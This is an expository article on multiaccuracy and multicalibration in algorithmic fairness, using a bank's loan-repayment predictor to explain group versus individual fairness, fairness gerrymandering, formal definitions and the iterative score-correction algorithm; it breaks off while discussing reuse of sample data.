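# Multiaccuracy and multicalibration: using fairness across many overlapping groups to approximate fairness to individuals

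## Why is fairness to groups too weak and fairness to individuals too hard to reach?

Multiaccuracy and multicalibration are conditions on statistical models that score people, for example by estimating the probability that a borrower will repay a loan or that a patient has a disease. Roughly, a model meets them when its estimates are right on average within each of a very large number of overlapping groups. Both ideas come from algorithmic fairness, a branch of computer science. The field grew quickly after 2016, when the news organisation ProPublica reported racial bias in COMPAS, a tool that US courts use to estimate a defendant's risk of reoffending.

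Most definitions of fairness in this field apply either to groups or to individuals (Casacuberta, Dwork and Vadhan, *Complexity-Theoretic Implications of Multicalibration*, 2024). Group definitions require that demographic groups, typically a few that do not overlap, receive similar treatment on average, but a model can meet this requirement and still treat many people badly. Individual definitions require similar treatment for any two people who are alike in the respects that matter for the task, but nobody can confirm that a model meets this requirement from a limited amount of data. Researchers proposed fairness to many groups as a bridge between the two.

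### Scores, outcomes and individual probabilities

A bank is deciding which mortgage applications to approve. The outcome for each applicant is 1 if the applicant would repay and 0 if not. A predictor is a function f that gives each applicant x a score f(x) between 0 and 1, which the bank reads as the probability of repayment. The bank might then lend to everyone whose score exceeds 0.6.

Some uncertainty remains however much data the bank collects. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues, 2017) compares the bank with a forecaster who has to say whether it will rain on a particular day a year from now. The paper assumes that every person has an individual probability, p*(x), which is the true probability of the outcome given all the information available to the algorithm, so if the bank knows only an applicant's postcode, everybody in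 that postcode has the same individual probability, however different their finances. Somebody with a 0.9 probability of repaying can still default. The bank never observes p*. It sees only outcomes, each recorded as a zero or a one, and normally has a single outcome for each person.

Using p* as a benchmark separates two sources of unfairness. The data may already reflect an injustice, as when past discrimination has lowered a community's wages so that its members really are less likely to repay. The learning algorithm may also add errors that make f depart further from p* for some people than for others. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues say that they address only the second source.

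### Three conditions on groups

The simplest precaution is to withhold race, sex and similar attributes from the model. *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (Hardt, Price and Srebro, 2016) calls this ineffective because other features often predict the missing attribute. A regulator therefore has to compare the model's results across groups. Three fairness conditions for doing so dominate the literature.

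Statistical parity holds when every group receives positive decisions at the same rate, so if the bank approves 40% of men, it also approves 40% of women. Equal error rates hold when the bank refuses the same fraction of would-be repayers in each group and approves the same fraction of would-be defaulters. Calibration within groups holds when scores match repayment rates in every group. For example, among the members of each group who receive the score 0.7, 70% repay.

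Statistical parity is the easiest to satisfy in bad faith. Hardt and colleagues point out that a bank can approve qualified applicants from one group and unqualified applicants from the other, as long as the percentages match. The bank may do this unintentionally if it has too little data about the second group to choose well. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) describes a deliberate version, in which a firm picks unqualified members of a minority so that their failure will justify excluding the minority later. It also describes a milder version, in which firms interview enough minority job candidates to pass an audit but take less care to invite the best ones. Parity is a problem even when everyone acts in good faith, because if repayment rates differ between groups, a perfect predictor would violate it.

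The other two conditions are more serious, and they conflict with each other. ProPublica complained that COMPAS more often overstated risk for black defendants and more often understated it for white defendants. Later analyses found that its scores were equally well calibrated for both groups. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved that both findings can be true, because a score that is calibrated for both groups will usually have unequal error rates. They extend equal error rates to scores with a condition called "balance", which requires that people who repay have the same average score in each group, and that people who default do too. Calibration and balance can hold together only if the groups have equal repayment rates or prediction is perfect.

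A little algebra gives the reason. Let b be the share of a group that repays, u the average score of its repayers and w the average score of its defaulters. Calibration makes the group's average score equal to b, so

b·u + (1 − b)·w = b, which rearranges to w / (1 − u) = b / (1 − b) whenever u is below 1.

Balance makes u and w the same in both groups. The left-hand side is therefore the same in both groups, so the right-hand side must be too, and so must b. The only exception is u = 1 and w = 0, which is perfect prediction.

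One therefore has to choose between calibration and balance. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues choose calibration and defend the choice with a weather example. A forecaster gives city A an 80% chance of rain on each of ten days, and city B a 20% chance. It then rains on eight of the days in A and two in B. The forecasts were about as good as they could be, because nothing known beforehand distinguished the sunny days in A from the rainy ones. Yet balance fails, because A's sunny days had a rain forecast of 0.8 and B's had one of 0.2. Unequal error rates are therefore not proof of discrimination. Hardt and colleagues would answer that requiring equal error rates shifts the burden of uncertainty from the group to the decision maker, who then has a reason to collect better data. That is a real advantage where the uncertainty comes from neglect, but a weaker one where, as with the weather, better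 data do not exist.

### Two ways to pass a group test and still harm people

Suppose the regulator chooses calibration. A community S has 1,000 applicants, of whom 300 each have a 0.9 probability of repaying and 700 each have a 0.3 probability. The average is 0.48. A predictor that gives every member of S the score 0.48 is perfectly calibrated on S, because 48% of the people with that score do repay. If the lending threshold is 0.6, the bank refuses all 1,000, including the 300 who are very likely to repay. Outside S, the same predictor may separate good risks from bad ones very precisely.

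This can happen without malice. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues imagine an algorithm that maximises the bank's returns. If S is small or poor on average, refining predictions outside S raises returns more, so the algorithm gives everyone in S the same low prediction. The bank may then deepen the community's under-representation by refusing members who could have repaid.

The second way to pass is to hide the error where two groups intersect. Let A and B be two yes/no attributes that divide the applicants into four cells of equal size, with these true repayment rates:

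| | B | not B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A** | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 |
| **not A** | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
| **Average** | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

A predictor that outputs 0.5 for everyone is correct on average for A, for B and for both of their complements, but it is wrong by 0.2 in each of the four cells. If the bank sets its threshold at 0.6, it rejects everyone, including the half of applicants who have a 70% chance of repaying. If it sets the threshold at 0.4, it lends to everyone, including the half who will mostly default.

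Imposing all three group conditions together would not help. Kleinberg and colleagues observe that when two groups have equal repayment rates, giving everybody the same score can satisfy calibration and balance at once, and statistical parity follows trivially. The groups compared in the table have equal repayment rates, so a constant score of 0.5 passes all these tests for A against not-A and for B against not-B.

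Kearns, Neel and colleagues (2018), in *Preventing Fairness Gerrymandering*, give the same construction for decisions, with race and gender as the two attributes. A classifier that accepts only black men and white women accepts half of all men, half of all women, half of all black people and half of all white people, but no black women. They call this pattern fairness gerrymandering and report that standard machine learning methods produced similar violations on real datasets. Gohar and Cheng (2023), in *A Survey on Intersectional Fairness in Machine Learning*, trace the concern to Kimberlé Crenshaw's 1989 theory of intersectionality, which holds that a black woman can face discrimination that neither women in general nor black people in general experience.

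Adding the table's four cells to the list of protected groups could fix the problem in that example, but another predictor may have errors that appear only at the intersection of three or five attributes. In the community S, the harmed group was "qualified members", which no list of demographic categories contains.

### Similar treatment for similar people

Dwork and colleagues drew the radical conclusion from failures of this kind and attached the guarantee to individuals. Their definition, which later writers usually date to its publication in 2012, starts from a distance d that measures how different two people are for the task at hand. A distance of 0 means that no relevant difference exists. For a predictor f, metric fairness then requires

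|f(x) − f(x')| ≤ d(x, x') for every pair of people x and x'.

If two applicants are 0.05 apart, their scores may differ by at most 0.05, whatever groups they belong to. (The original version covers randomised decisions and compares the probabilities of each result. For a yes/no decision the two versions are equivalent.) Within these constraints, the bank may pursue its own interest. Dwork and colleagues show that finding its best permitted policy is a linear program, a type of optimisation problem that computers solve efficiently.

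If the distance between people is measured sensibly, this requirement blocks the group-average trick. The qualified members of S are close to qualified people outside S, so if those outside score 0.9, the qualified members of S must score nearly as high. The requirement also rules out what Dwork and colleagues call reverse tokenism, in which a bank rejects one outstanding majority applicant so that it can cite the case when minority applicants complain.

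However, metric fairness does not ensure accuracy, because it limits how differently a predictor may treat people but never requires it to treat them differently. The constant predictor from the table satisfies it for any choice of distance. Accuracy therefore depends on the bank wanting to predict well.

The larger difficulty is that somebody must supply d. Dwork and colleagues called this one of the most challenging parts of their framework. They imagined that a regulator or a civil rights organisation would propose the distance, publish it and keep it open to revision. Kim, Reingold and Rothblum (2018) warn in *Fairness Through Computationally-Bounded Awareness* that credit scores, an obvious candidate for loans, may encode historical discrimination, and a predictor that is fair relative to a biased distance passes the bias on.

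The right distance is also not a purely technical matter. *Effort-aware Fairness* (2025) proposes counting two people as similar only if they have also made similar efforts, with an adjustable weight for effort against the other features. Reasonable people will choose different weights and so reach different verdicts on whether the same predictor is fair.

The problem is still open after fifteen years. Olson, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalizing Individual Fairness via Gradient Descent and Bradley-Terry Models*, write that the difficulty of obtaining the distance has kept individual fairness from being widely adopted, even in personalised medicine, where they consider it critical. Their method learns the distance by asking experts easier questions, of the form "is patient i more similar to j or to k?", and tolerates some wrong answers. They prove that the estimate converges to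 the true distance if that distance has a particular algebraic form (a weighted straight-line distance between lists of features) and the experts' mistakes follow a particular statistical law. This is real progress where those assumptions hold, but it does not address whether the experts' sense of similarity is fair.

Without such assumptions about d, the number of pairs is a second obstacle. The condition covers every pair, and a million applicants form about 500 billion pairs. An expert panel that judges 10,000 of them sees one pair in 50 million. If the panel finds no violation in a random sample of that size, we can conclude with 95% confidence that fewer than about 0.03% of pairs violate the condition, but that could still be about 150 million pairs. Because d may be arbitrary, the judged pairs give no information about the others. Kim and colleagues therefore state that no method based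 on sampled pairs can guarantee metric fairness.

Requiring f(x) to equal p*(x) for each person would avoid the need to specify a distance, but the bank can't estimate p* for one person without relying on groups. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues note that |p*(x) − p*(x')| is a natural distance in many applications, so a predictor that matched p* would also be fair to individuals in this sense. However, a single repayment is compatible with an individual probability of either 0.9 or 0.2, so the bank has to pool that person with others and assume that they are alike.

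### Groups that a limited computation can pick out

Protecting every possible group also fails as a middle ground between protecting a few broad groups and protecting each individual. Kearns and colleagues point out that any imperfect classifier is unfair to the group of people it misclassified. Someone can always define this group after the fact, and protecting it would require perfect prediction.

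Hébert-Johnson and colleagues frame the same problem as a question of blame. Suppose that years after the loans were made, a critic finds a set of borrowers who repaid far more often than the predictor had estimated. Either the learning algorithm underestimated them or they were lucky. For Hébert-Johnson and colleagues, the answer depends on whether anyone could have identified the set beforehand, with reasonable effort, from the data at hand. The algorithm should have found these borrowers if a simple rule applied to the application forms picks them out, but the bank could not have known if the only way to describe them is to list their names.

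In 2017, the two teams independently proposed a compromise, which is to protect every sufficiently large group that a limited computation can identify. Their approach uses a group class C, a collection of groups that each have a simple rule for deciding from a person's data whether that person is a member. It also sets a group share γ, the smallest fraction of the population that a protected group may make up. The predictor must do well simultaneously on all groups in C of at least that size. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues apply the idea to calibration, and Kearns and colleagues apply it to statistical parity and error rates.

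The rules in C need not mention race, sex or any other protected attribute. Suppose that the conjunction of four attributes "member of S, in steady work, no missed payments, some savings" describes the 300 qualified applicants in the community S. If C contains all conjunctions of four attributes, these applicants are a protected group on which the score of 0.48 is wrong by 0.42, so the group-average trick fails. In the table, the constant 0.5 passes when C contains only single attributes, but fails in all four cells when C contains conjunctions of two attributes.

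Small decision trees are another common choice. A decision tree is a series of yes/no questions in which each answer determines the next question. After a fixed number of questions, the answers determine whether the person is in the group. Unlike a conjunction, a tree with two questions can describe "exactly one of A and B", which joins the two cells with a repayment rate of 0.7 into a single group containing half the applicants.

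Such classes are large even when the rules are short. With 20 yes/no attributes the numbers are as follows, where a conjunction may use either value of each attribute:

| Group class | Number of groups |
|---|---|
| One attribute | 40 |
| Conjunctions of two attributes | 760 |
| Conjunctions of four attributes | 77,520 |
| Complete profiles (all 20 attributes) | 1,048,576 |
| Decision trees with three questions per person | at most 194 billion |
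| Every possible combination of profiles | a number with more than 315,000 digits |

The figure for trees counts the ways to write a tree down, and many of these describe the same group. The last row is the demand to protect every possible combination of people, which cannot be met.

Estimating averages for many groups takes only modestly more data than for one. Kearns and colleagues note that the data needed to estimate one average for each of 2^d groups grows only in proportion to d. By a standard bound, a random sample of about 18,400 applicants is enough to estimate the share of all applicants who belong to one given group and repay, to within 0.01 and with 95% confidence. Doing this for all 1,048,576 profiles simultaneously takes about 88,000 applicants, less than five times as many.

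Group size limits the guarantee. An error of 0.01 measured over all applicants is an error of 0.5 in the repayment rate of a group that makes up 2% of them. If the 20 attributes are independent and evenly split, a group defined by four of them contains one applicant in 16, or 6,250 people in a file of 100,000. A group defined by all 20 contains about 0.1 people on average. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues therefore exclude groups below the share γ, while Kearns and colleagues give violations less weight in smaller groups.

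The remaining obstacle is computation. A bank can check 77,520 groups one by one on an ordinary computer. It cannot check 194 billion trees this way every time it adjusts its predictor, and each additional attribute increases the number of trees. According to *Towards Provably Fair Machine Learning* (2026), existing implementations fix a list of candidate groups in advance, so their guarantees cover only those groups.

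## What do multiaccuracy and multicalibration require of a model?

Once the bank has chosen a group class C, it needs a test of whether its predictor does well enough on each group in C. Multiaccuracy compares a group's average score with its repayment rate. Multicalibration makes the same comparison separately for each score that members of the group receive.

### The right average in every group

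A predictor f is multiaccurate for C, with tolerance α, if

|E[c(x)(f(x) − y)]| ≤ α for every c in C.

x is a person drawn at random from the population, and y is that person's outcome, 1 or 0. The residual f(x) − y is positive when the score was too high and negative when it was too low. The function c represents a group and equals 1 for members and 0 for everyone else, so multiplying by c(x) removes non-members from the calculation. E is the average over the population. Over a large group, the chance variation in individual outcomes averages out, leaving the gap between the average score and the average of p*.

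Some papers code members as +1 and non-members as −1, or let c take any value in between to express degrees of membership. If C includes the whole population, switching from 0/1 to ±1 coding multiplies the permitted error by at most three.

The formula averages over the whole population, not just the group. Suppose the community S from the previous section is part of a pool of 20,000 applicants. Its 300 qualified members are then 1.5% of the pool. Their score of 0.48 is too low by 0.42, but this contributes only 0.015 × 0.42 = 0.0063 to the population average. The predictor is therefore within a tolerance of 0.01, even though the bank refuses all 300.

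Hébert-Johnson and colleagues divide by the size of the group, so the average residual among its members must be at most α, and the full error of 0.42 counts. To keep the error within α inside every group of share γ or more, the undivided version needs a tolerance of αγ. For example, keeping the 300 applicants' average score within 0.05 of the truth would require a tolerance of 0.00075.

In *Multiaccuracy*, Kim, Ghorbani and Zou (2018) use the version that isn't divided by the group's share, but the share appears in the guarantee they derive from it. They assume that a person's features determine the outcome, and that some function in C nearly reproduces the outcomes in a group of share γ, with an average discrepancy of τ over the population. If the bank then rounds a multiaccurate predictor's scores to yes or no, the results are wrong for at most a fraction 2(α + τ)/γ of the group. When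 α + τ is 0.01, that is at most 20% of a group that makes up a tenth of the population. For a group that makes up a fiftieth, the bound is 100%, so it guarantees nothing.

Hébert-Johnson and colleagues still need the minimum share γ because dividing adds no information about small groups. Their version protects all groups equally down to that cut-off, while the undivided version protects groups less the smaller they are.

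### Errors that cancel inside a group

Suppose half of a group receives the score 0.2 and has a true repayment rate of 0.4, while the other half receives 0.8 and has a true rate of 0.6. The group's average score and repayment rate are both 0.5, so the multiaccuracy error is zero even though every score is wrong by 0.2.

These errors affect the bank's lending decisions. If it breaks even on loans with a repayment probability of 0.3, it will refuse the lower half of the group, even though lending to them would be profitable. If it breaks even at 0.7, it will lend to the upper half, and twice as many of them will default as it expected. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues give a more extreme example, in which everyone in a group has an individual probability of 1/2 but the predictor gives half of them a score of 1 and the rest a score of 0. The average score is correct even though the two halves don't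 actually differ.

Multicalibration rules this out. It requires that, among the members of each group who receive the score v, a fraction close to v repay. Recent papers commonly combine all these comparisons into one number, as Okoroafor (2026) does in *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration with an ERM Oracle*. With groups coded as 0 and 1, the requirement is

max over c in C of Σ_v |E[c(x) 1{f(x) = v} (v − y)]| ≤ α.

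The factor 1{f(x) = v} equals 1 if the person received the score v and 0 otherwise. The sum Σ_v adds the results for all the scores f uses, which must be finite in number. The maximum is the largest total for any group. If the group in the example is the whole population, each half contributes 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so the total is 0.2.

The absolute value bars are inside the sum, so an overestimate at one score cannot offset an underestimate at another. If we moved them outside, the formula would become the multiaccuracy error, and the two contributions of 0.1 would cancel. A predictor that is multicalibrated with tolerance α is therefore also multiaccurate with tolerance α.

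Multicalibration is multiaccuracy on a longer list of groups. For each group c in C and each score v, the list also contains the members of c who received the score v. These extra groups depend on the predictor, so their membership changes every time the bank corrects a score.

### Scores that few people receive

Definitions of multicalibration also differ in how they treat rare scores. Suppose a predictor uses 1,000 scores and gives each to 0.1% of the population. Each score can then contribute at most 0.001 to a population average. If the test were applied to each score separately, without dividing by the number of people who received it, a tolerance of 0.001 would let any such predictor pass.

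Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prevent this by measuring the error at each score relative to the number of group members who received it. Because the average of a few outcomes depends mostly on chance, they also let the predictor fail this requirement on up to a fraction α of each group. They sort scores into intervals. With α = 0.1 and ten intervals, they ignore any interval that holds less than 1% of a group's members, so the ignored intervals together hold less than 10% of the group.

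The summed form blocks the same trick by adding up the errors, since splitting one score into many does not reduce the total. *Kernel Multiaccuracy*, by Long, Alghamdi and colleagues, uses a stricter definition that separately bounds the error at every score, however rare, relative to everyone who received that score. A score that one person in 10,000 receives then counts as much as one that half the population receives, and the bank will need a great deal of data to check the rare score.

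These choices affect what a reported error means. If the group with scores of 0.2 and 0.8 makes up a tenth of the population, its error is 0.2 under the original definition but 0.02 in the summed form. A summed error of 0.02 can therefore come from small errors across the whole population or from large errors in one minority.

### What overall calibration adds to multiaccuracy

Researchers have defined several weaker and stronger versions of these two conditions. The weakest is accuracy on average, which requires only that the average score in the whole population match the average outcome. It is equivalent to multiaccuracy when the only group in the class C is the whole population.

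Predicting well does not guarantee even this. Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2026), in *Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction*, prove that a predictor can do about as well as every rule in C, by a wide range of measures of loss, and still miss the overall average by 0.25. Their argument runs roughly as follows. Suppose half of all applicants repay and no rule in C helps to tell which half. Giving everyone 0.5 is then about as good as anything in C. Raising the score to 1 for everyone who will repay, and leaving the others at 0.5, improves the predictor because each change moves a score towards the truth. But the average score is now 0.75, although only half of applicants repay.

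Multiaccuracy extends the check on averages to every group in C. A stronger requirement adds calibration, but only over the population as a whole. *Loss Minimization through the Lens of Outcome Indistinguishability* (2022) calls this combination calibrated multiaccuracy and finds that it is only slightly harder to achieve than multiaccuracy alone.

Casacuberta, Gopalan and colleagues (2025), in *How Global Calibration Strengthens Multiaccuracy*, show how much the extra requirement is worth. They ask whether a bank that sees only the scores can decide as well as it could with the best simple rule in C. With multiaccuracy alone, the scores can be useless. A small version of their example has three yes/no attributes, independent and evenly split, and applicants who repay exactly when they have at least two of the three. C contains every group that the first two attributes can define. The predictor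 has learned the role of the third attribute the wrong way round:

| First two attributes | Share of applicants | Third attribute present | Third attribute absent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both present | 1/4 | repays, score 1 | repays, score 1 |
| Exactly one present | 1/2 | repays, score 0 | defaults, score 1 |
| Neither present | 1/4 | defaults, score 0 | defaults, score 0 |

In every row the average score equals the repayment rate (1, 1/2 and 0), so the predictor is perfectly multiaccurate. But half of the applicants with the score 1 default, and half of those with the score 0 repay. A bank that looks only at the scores would therefore do no better than if it tossed a coin, while a simple rule from C, "lend to anyone who has the first attribute", is right 75% of the time.

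Casacuberta and colleagues prove that 75% is also the accuracy a rule in C must exceed for multiaccuracy to guarantee decisions that are better than chance. If the best rule is right a fraction a of the time, a bank that approves each applicant with probability equal to their score is right at least 2a − 1 of the time. A rule that is right 90% of the time therefore guarantees only that the bank is right at least 80% of the time.

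If the predictor is also calibrated overall, the loss disappears, and lending to everyone with a score above 1/2 is at least as good as the best rule in C, apart from a small error due to the tolerance. The proof compares margins, where a rule's margin is the fraction of cases it gets right minus the fraction it gets wrong.

- Calibration fixes the margin of the threshold rule. Among people with the score v, a fraction v repay, so the rule's margin there is |2v − 1|.
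- Multiaccuracy limits the margin of every rule in C. Such a rule would have the same margin if outcomes really occurred with the probabilities that f gives, and in that case no rule could do better than |2v − 1| among people with the score v.

Neither calibration nor multiaccuracy is enough alone. A constant score of 0.5 is calibrated whenever half of the applicants repay, but it doesn't help the bank choose among them. Recalibrating the scores in the table would change them all to 0.5. That would break multiaccuracy, because applicants with both of the first two attributes always repay, and the bank would have to correct the predictor again.

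The result is good news for the decision maker, but it concerns decisions averaged over the whole population. Calibrated multiaccuracy can still leave a group with misleading scores. Let a group G contain half of the people at each of two scores, with these repayment rates:

| | Score 0.2 | Score 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Group G** | 40% | 60% |
| **Everyone else** | 0% | 100% |
| **All applicants** | 20% | 80% |

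The predictor is calibrated overall, and its average score is correct both for G and for everyone else. But it is still off by 0.2 at both scores in G, as in the earlier example. Opposite errors outside G cancel these errors in the bottom row.

### Between multiaccuracy and multicalibration

Gopalan, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Low-Degree Multicalibration*, define a series of intermediate conditions that address errors of this kind. They multiply each residual by a weight w that depends only on the person's score:

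|E[c(x) w(f(x)) (y − f(x))]| ≤ α for every c in C and every w in a chosen set.

If the only weight is the constant 1, the requirement is multiaccuracy. Degree-2 multicalibration adds the score as a weight, degree 3 adds its square, and so on. Weights that each equal 1 on one narrow interval of scores and 0 elsewhere give a version of full multicalibration.

In group G, the errors of +0.2 and −0.2 cancel when the weight is constant. When the weight is the score, the second error counts four times as much as the first, so the errors contribute a total of 0.03 to the population average. The predictor therefore fails degree-2 multicalibration at any tolerance below 0.03.

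Degree 2 already prevents a predictor from exaggerating the differences within a group. To see why, set the tolerance to zero and write E_G for the average over the members of G. The degree-2 condition makes E_G[f·p*] equal to E_G[f²], so

E_G[(p* − f)²] = E_G[p*²] − 2E_G[f·p*] + E_G[f²] = E_G[p*²] − E_G[f²].

A square is never negative, so E_G[f²] is at most E_G[p*²]. Since multiaccuracy makes the averages of f and p* equal, the scores in G cannot have a larger variance than the individual probabilities. The example breaks this limit, because scores of 0.2 and 0.8 have a variance of 0.09, while individual probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.01. If all members of a group have the same individual probability, a predictor that meets the condition exactly must give them all the same score.

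The inequality allows scores to vary less than p*, but not more, so a model can still give everyone in the community S the score 0.48 unless C also contains the qualified members as a group.

Degree-2 multicalibration and calibrated multiaccuracy both lie between multiaccuracy and multicalibration, but neither implies the other. The predictor in the last table satisfies calibrated multiaccuracy but not degree-2 multicalibration. To see that the opposite can also happen, suppose that in every group, a third of the members receive each of the scores 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and the repayment rates at those scores are 0.3, 0.3 and 0.9. The errors average to zero both unweighted and weighted by the score, so the predictor satisfies degree-2 multicalibration, but none of its three scores is calibrated.

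### A different group at every score

Multicalibration picks one group and adds up its errors over all scores. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold (2023), in *Swap Agnostic Learning, or Characterizing Omniprediction via Multicalibration*, strengthen it by letting a critic choose a new group at every score. In the formula, the sum and the maximum change places:

Σ_v max over c in C of |E[c(x) 1{f(x) = v} (v − y)]| ≤ α.

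Swap multicalibration measures error by picking the worst-affected group separately at each score. Imagine a predictor with ten scores, each given to a tenth of the population, and ten groups. At each score, a different group includes half of the people. Their repayment rate is 0.2 above the score, and the other half's is 0.2 below it. Every group's scores are accurate everywhere else. Each group's total error, and therefore the multicalibration error, is 0.1 × 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.01. The swap error is 0.1, because it adds together the errors of the ten different groups.

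The difference matters when deciding which scores to trust. For each group, ordinary multicalibration limits how many people receive a score that is unreliable for that group. In the example, that is 10% of people for each group, but no score is reliable for all ten groups. If the swap error is small, most people receive a score that is reliable for every group in C.

Gopalan, Kim and Reingold nevertheless regard the two notions as essentially equivalent. The original algorithm for multicalibration already produces swap-multicalibrated predictors. Rounding the scores of any multicalibrated predictor to a grid of width δ also gives a swap error of at most 2√(α/δ) + δ, where α is the original error. This bound can be much larger than α. If α is one in a million, the best grid has a width of 0.01 and the bound is 0.03.

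### How the guarantee depends on the group class

All of these conditions depend on which groups C contains. In the four-cell example from the previous section, the constant score of 0.5 has the right average for A, B and their complements, but not for their intersections. If C contains only the first four groups, this predictor is perfectly multicalibrated as well as multiaccurate, because it gives everyone the same score, so errors at different scores cannot cancel out within a group. If C also contains "A and B", whose members repay at a rate of 0.3, the same predictor has an error of 0.2 within that group, or 0.05 in the undivided form, and fails both conditions at any smaller tolerance.

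The guarantee also extends to some groups outside C. Gopalan, Kim and Reingold observe that it carries over to weighted sums of functions in C, with an error that grows in proportion to the total weight. The complement of A is the whole population minus A, so a predictor that is accurate on average and accurate on A is also accurate on the complement, with at most twice the error. The same reasoning applies to the union of two groups that do not overlap, which is their sum. The intersection of A and B is a product rather than a sum, so accuracy on A and on B does not guarantee accuracy on it. Fairness gerrymandering works at intersections for this reason, so C must include them explicitly.

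C can even be infinite. Long and colleagues use a family of functions that, with a suitable choice, can approximate any continuous function of a person's features. To keep the requirement achievable, they limit each function's norm, which grows with the function's size and with how abruptly it changes. A function that sharply singles out a small cluster of people has to be scaled down to stay within the limit, so errors on that cluster count for less. The bank then has no fixed list of protected groups, but a group gets less protection the harder it is to describe.

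If C contained every set of people that the features can distinguish, either condition would force f to equal p*. The people whose scores are higher than their individual probabilities would form a set in C, and their average residual is positive unless the set is empty. With zero tolerance it must therefore be empty, and so must the set of people whose scores are too low. With a tolerance of α in the undivided form, each of these two sets adds at most α to the average distance between f and p* over the population, so that distance is at most 2α. With this C, multiaccuracy alone would give almost everyone an accurate individual score, but the bank would have to learn p* itself from a single outcome per person.

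## How does an algorithm find the groups a model gets wrong and correct it?

A bank that cannot learn p* for every person can still start with any predictor, find a group in C whose scores are wrong, correct those scores and search again. The algorithms in this section all follow that pattern but differ in how they search, how they change the scores and when they stop.

### Correcting one score level at a time

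The multicalibration algorithm that Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2017 divides the range from 0 to 1 into intervals of width λ, for example ten intervals of width 0.1, and then proceeds as follows:

1. Give everyone the score 0.5.
2. Pick a group in C and a score interval, and collect the group's members whose scores lie in that interval. Skip this set if it holds only a tiny fraction of the group.
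3. Compare the set's average score with its repayment rate.
4. If the two differ by more than the tolerance, add the difference to the score of everyone in the set. Reset any score above 1 to 1 and any score below 0 to 0.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every group and interval until a complete pass makes no correction.
6. Replace the scores in each interval with their average.

If a set has an average score of 0.62 and a repayment rate of 0.70, step 4 raises every member's score by 0.08. Members whose scores differed slightly before the correction still have slightly different scores afterwards. Step 6 removes these small differences, changing each score by at most λ.

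For multiaccuracy, a simpler version leaves out the intervals and shifts the scores of the whole group.

The finished predictor is a list of corrections, each consisting of a group, an interval and a shift. To score a new applicant, the bank starts at 0.5 and goes through the list in order. It applies each shift only if the applicant belongs to the group and their current score lies in the interval. C may contain billions of groups, but the list has only one entry for each correction the algorithm made.

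### A run on four cells

The example in the first section has four equally large cells. People with both attributes A and B, or with neither, repay at a rate of 0.3, and people with exactly one repay at a rate of 0.7. Let C contain four groups: everyone, A, B, and A-and-B. Suppose the bank knows every repayment rate exactly and checks the groups in the order A-and-B, A, B, everyone.

| Correction | A and B | A only | B only | Neither | Mean squared distance to p* |
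|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.04 |
| Move A-and-B to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.03 |
| Move A's members still at 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.02 |
| Move B's members still at 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.01 |
| Move everyone still at 0.5 to 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0 |

At the start, A's average score is right because the errors in its two cells cancel out. Correcting A-and-B lowers that average to 0.4, below A's repayment rate of 0.5. Even a correct adjustment to one group can make the average score wrong for an overlapping group, so the algorithm has to keep rechecking groups that have already passed.

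The last step corrects the scores of people with neither attribute, even though C has no group for them. By then they are the only people who still have a score of 0.5, so the algorithm can identify them by that score.

The order of the checks affects which corrections the bank makes. If it checks everyone first, then A, B and A-and-B, it needs five corrections over three passes, but it ends with the same scores.

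The multiaccuracy version is much slower here because it shifts whole groups. After lowering the scores in A-and-B to 0.3, it raises every score in A by 0.1, including those it just corrected. It then raises every score in B, which changes the corrected scores again. The scores do approach the right values, but after eight corrections two of the cells are still wrong by about 0.15.

### Why the corrections come to an end

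Hébert-Johnson and colleagues use the mean squared distance between f and p*, shown in the last column of the table, to prove that the algorithm eventually stops even if corrections undo one another.

Let m be the share of the population in the set to be corrected, and let δ be the set's repayment rate minus its average score. The correction adds δ to each member's score, so one member's squared distance falls by

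(p* − f)² − (p* − f − δ)² = 2δ(p* − f) − δ².

The average of p* − f over the set is δ, so the average fall is 2δ² − δ² = δ². Over the whole population, the distance falls by m·δ². In the table, each correction moves a quarter of the population by 0.2 and lowers the distance by 0.25 × 0.04 = 0.01. Resetting scores to the range from 0 to 1 cannot increase the distance, since p* lies in that range.

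A correction can therefore make some group's average worse, but it always brings the predictor as a whole closer to p*. The squared distance starts at no more than 0.25, because no probability is further than 0.5 from the starting prediction of 0.5. It can't fall below zero, so the number of corrections is limited.

- For multiaccuracy, every corrected group has a share of at least γ and an error above α. The algorithm makes at most 1/(4γα²) corrections, which is 500 if γ is 0.05 and α is 0.1.
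- For multicalibration, the corrected set can be as small as αλγ, because it is only part of a group. The limit becomes 1/(4α³λγ), or 50,000 with ten intervals.

These figures assume exact repayment rates. With estimated rates, Hébert-Johnson and colleagues guarantee less progress per correction, so the limit on corrections is about 5 times as high for multiaccuracy and 16 times as high for multicalibration. All these limits are worst cases, and the run above needed only four corrections.

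The number of groups in C does not appear in either limit. A larger C makes each search longer but does not raise the limit on corrections.

The bank can do all of this without knowing p*. It can monitor the mean squared difference between scores and actual outcomes, which exceeds the distance to p* by the average of p*(1 − p*). That average does not depend on the predictor, so both measures fall by the same amount. In the example, the mean squared difference between scores and outcomes falls from 0.25 to 0.21.

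### Checking repeatedly against the same data

In practice the bank estimates repayment rates from a sample. This causes little trouble for multiaccuracy because the groups are fixed in advance, so a sample large enough to estimate every group's rate works for all the corrections.

For multicalibration, the sets depend on the current scores, which depend on earlier corrections that partly reflect chance patterns in the sample. If the bank checks the new scores on the same sample, those patterns will make the scores look better calibrated than they are.

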